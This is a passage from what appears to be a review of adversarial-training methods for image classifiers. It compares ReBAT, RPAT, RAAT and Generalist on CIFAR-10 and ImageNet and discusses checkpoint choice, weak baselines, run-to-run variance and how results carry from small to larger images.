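
### Recent methods that change something else

Four recent methods try to improve the same trade-off without weighting individual pictures.

ReBAT (2023) treats adversarial training as a game between the network and the attack. In this view, the network overfits because it gains too large an advantage once the learning rate drops. ReBAT restores the balance by cutting the learning rate less sharply or strengthening the attack, and it also averages the network's parameters over training.

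Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), by Wang and Liu, adds a loss term that is meant to make the raw class scores change steadily as a picture moves from its clean to its attacked version, so that the scores for a picture halfway between the two are halfway between their scores.

Wang and colleagues (2026) propose Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), which uses much weaker attacks on correctly classified pictures near the decision boundary. It also blends two attacked variants of a picture and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two clean variants, mixed in the same proportions.

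In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones. They average the two copies' parameters into a single network and regularly copy the result back to both.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18-type networks. The baseline for ReBAT is AT with parameter averaging, so the comparison excludes the benefit of averaging.

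| Method | Baseline | Clean | AutoAttack | Change in clean | Change in AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | AT with averaging | 82.09% | 50.72% | −1.41 | +0.83 |
| RPAT | AT | 83.20% | 48.00% | +0.28 | +1.26 |
| RPAT | ReBAT | 82.63% | 51.00% | +0.54 | +0.28 |
| RAAT | AT | 83.69% | 47.94% | +0.77 | +1.20 |
| RAAT | ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% | +0.67 | +0.93 |
| Generalist | AT | 89.09% | 46.07% | +4.77 | +1.70 |

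Apart from Generalist, these methods gain about as much as the better weighting rules. ReBAT mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness. Compared with parameter averaging on a WideResNet-34-10, it gains 2.1 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

RPAT's effect depends on the method it is added to. It raises AT's robust accuracy by 1.3 points but lowers that of TRADES by 0.15, and it lowers MART's clean accuracy by 2.5 points. RAAT's lead over AT is partly due to consistency training in general. In the same tests, an earlier method that matches predictions on two attacked variants reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy. RAAT beats it by less than 0.3 points on each measure, which is about the same as the variation between runs.

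Generalist has the largest gain in clean accuracy. On a WideResNet-32-10, it raised clean accuracy from 87.32% to 91.03%, closing about half of the gap, and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.11% to 52.91%. Training one network on an equal mix of the clean and adversarial losses gave 89.27% clean and 44.81% AutoAttack accuracy, so separating the two tasks seems to help. Generalist should also take little compute, because the copy of the network that trains on clean images needs no attacks.

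However, parameter averaging may explain much of Generalist's gain in robust accuracy. In Wang and Liu's comparison, AT with averaging reached 87.66% clean and 52.65% robust accuracy on a similar network. Its robust accuracy was almost as high as Generalist's, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower. This is only a rough check because the networks and training schedules differ, but Generalist's gain in clean accuracy looks more secure than its gain in robust accuracy.

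### Checkpoints, baselines and repeated runs

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than how the examples are weighted. In the MeoW tests, standard AT's accuracy under PGD-20 fell between its best and last checkpoints by almost three times MeoW's largest gain under AutoAttack. Wang and Liu handle this well by selecting every method's checkpoint on PGD-20 accuracy and keeping AutoAttack for the final test. They also report results for the last checkpoint, where RPAT's AutoAttack accuracy is only 0.4 points lower than at its best checkpoint.

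Weak baselines are harder to rule out. The RPAT and RAAT papers take many of the scores for competing methods from earlier work, and both list MAIL with 79.50% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18. Wang and colleagues (2021) reported 81.84% and 50.60% for MAIL-TRADES on a very similar ResNet-18, so the newer papers beat a much weaker version of the method. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues (2026) list MAIL's clean accuracy as 60.74% in one table and 46.50% in another, for two networks of nearly the same size. These comparisons also omit MeoW and ARoW, which have some of the best results of any weighting rules.

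Chance differences between training runs explain less. MAIL-TRADES and TRADES differ by 0.50 points under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.37 over five runs. The difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real, though small. For MeoW-TRADES, the difference is almost 15 times its standard error. But repeating a run doesn't correct a badly chosen penalty factor or a baseline that lacks parameter averaging.

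It is also hard to attribute results to the weights when a method changes the loss in other ways, as MeoW-AT, BAT and ARoW do. MeoW-TRADES is a cleaner test of the weights, but TRADES with a retuned penalty factor would be a fairer baseline for it.

### Small images

Most of this evidence comes from 32 × 32 pixel images. The MAIL and MeoW experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, while BAT, MART, VIR and SAAD also have results on Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64). IAAT has results on the full ImageNet, but it changes the attack strength, not the sample weight.

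Generalist improved accuracy less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so gains on small images may not carry over to larger ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. On a WideResNet-50-2, it raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 and 6.8 points for the wide network on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points.

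The strongest ImageNet models also differ from the networks in the weighting experiments. Bunzel lists a Swin-L, a large transformer, as the most robust, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. Such a network could have a different amount of robust overfitting and a different set of hard images, so a weighting rule tuned on a ResNet-18 might need new settings.
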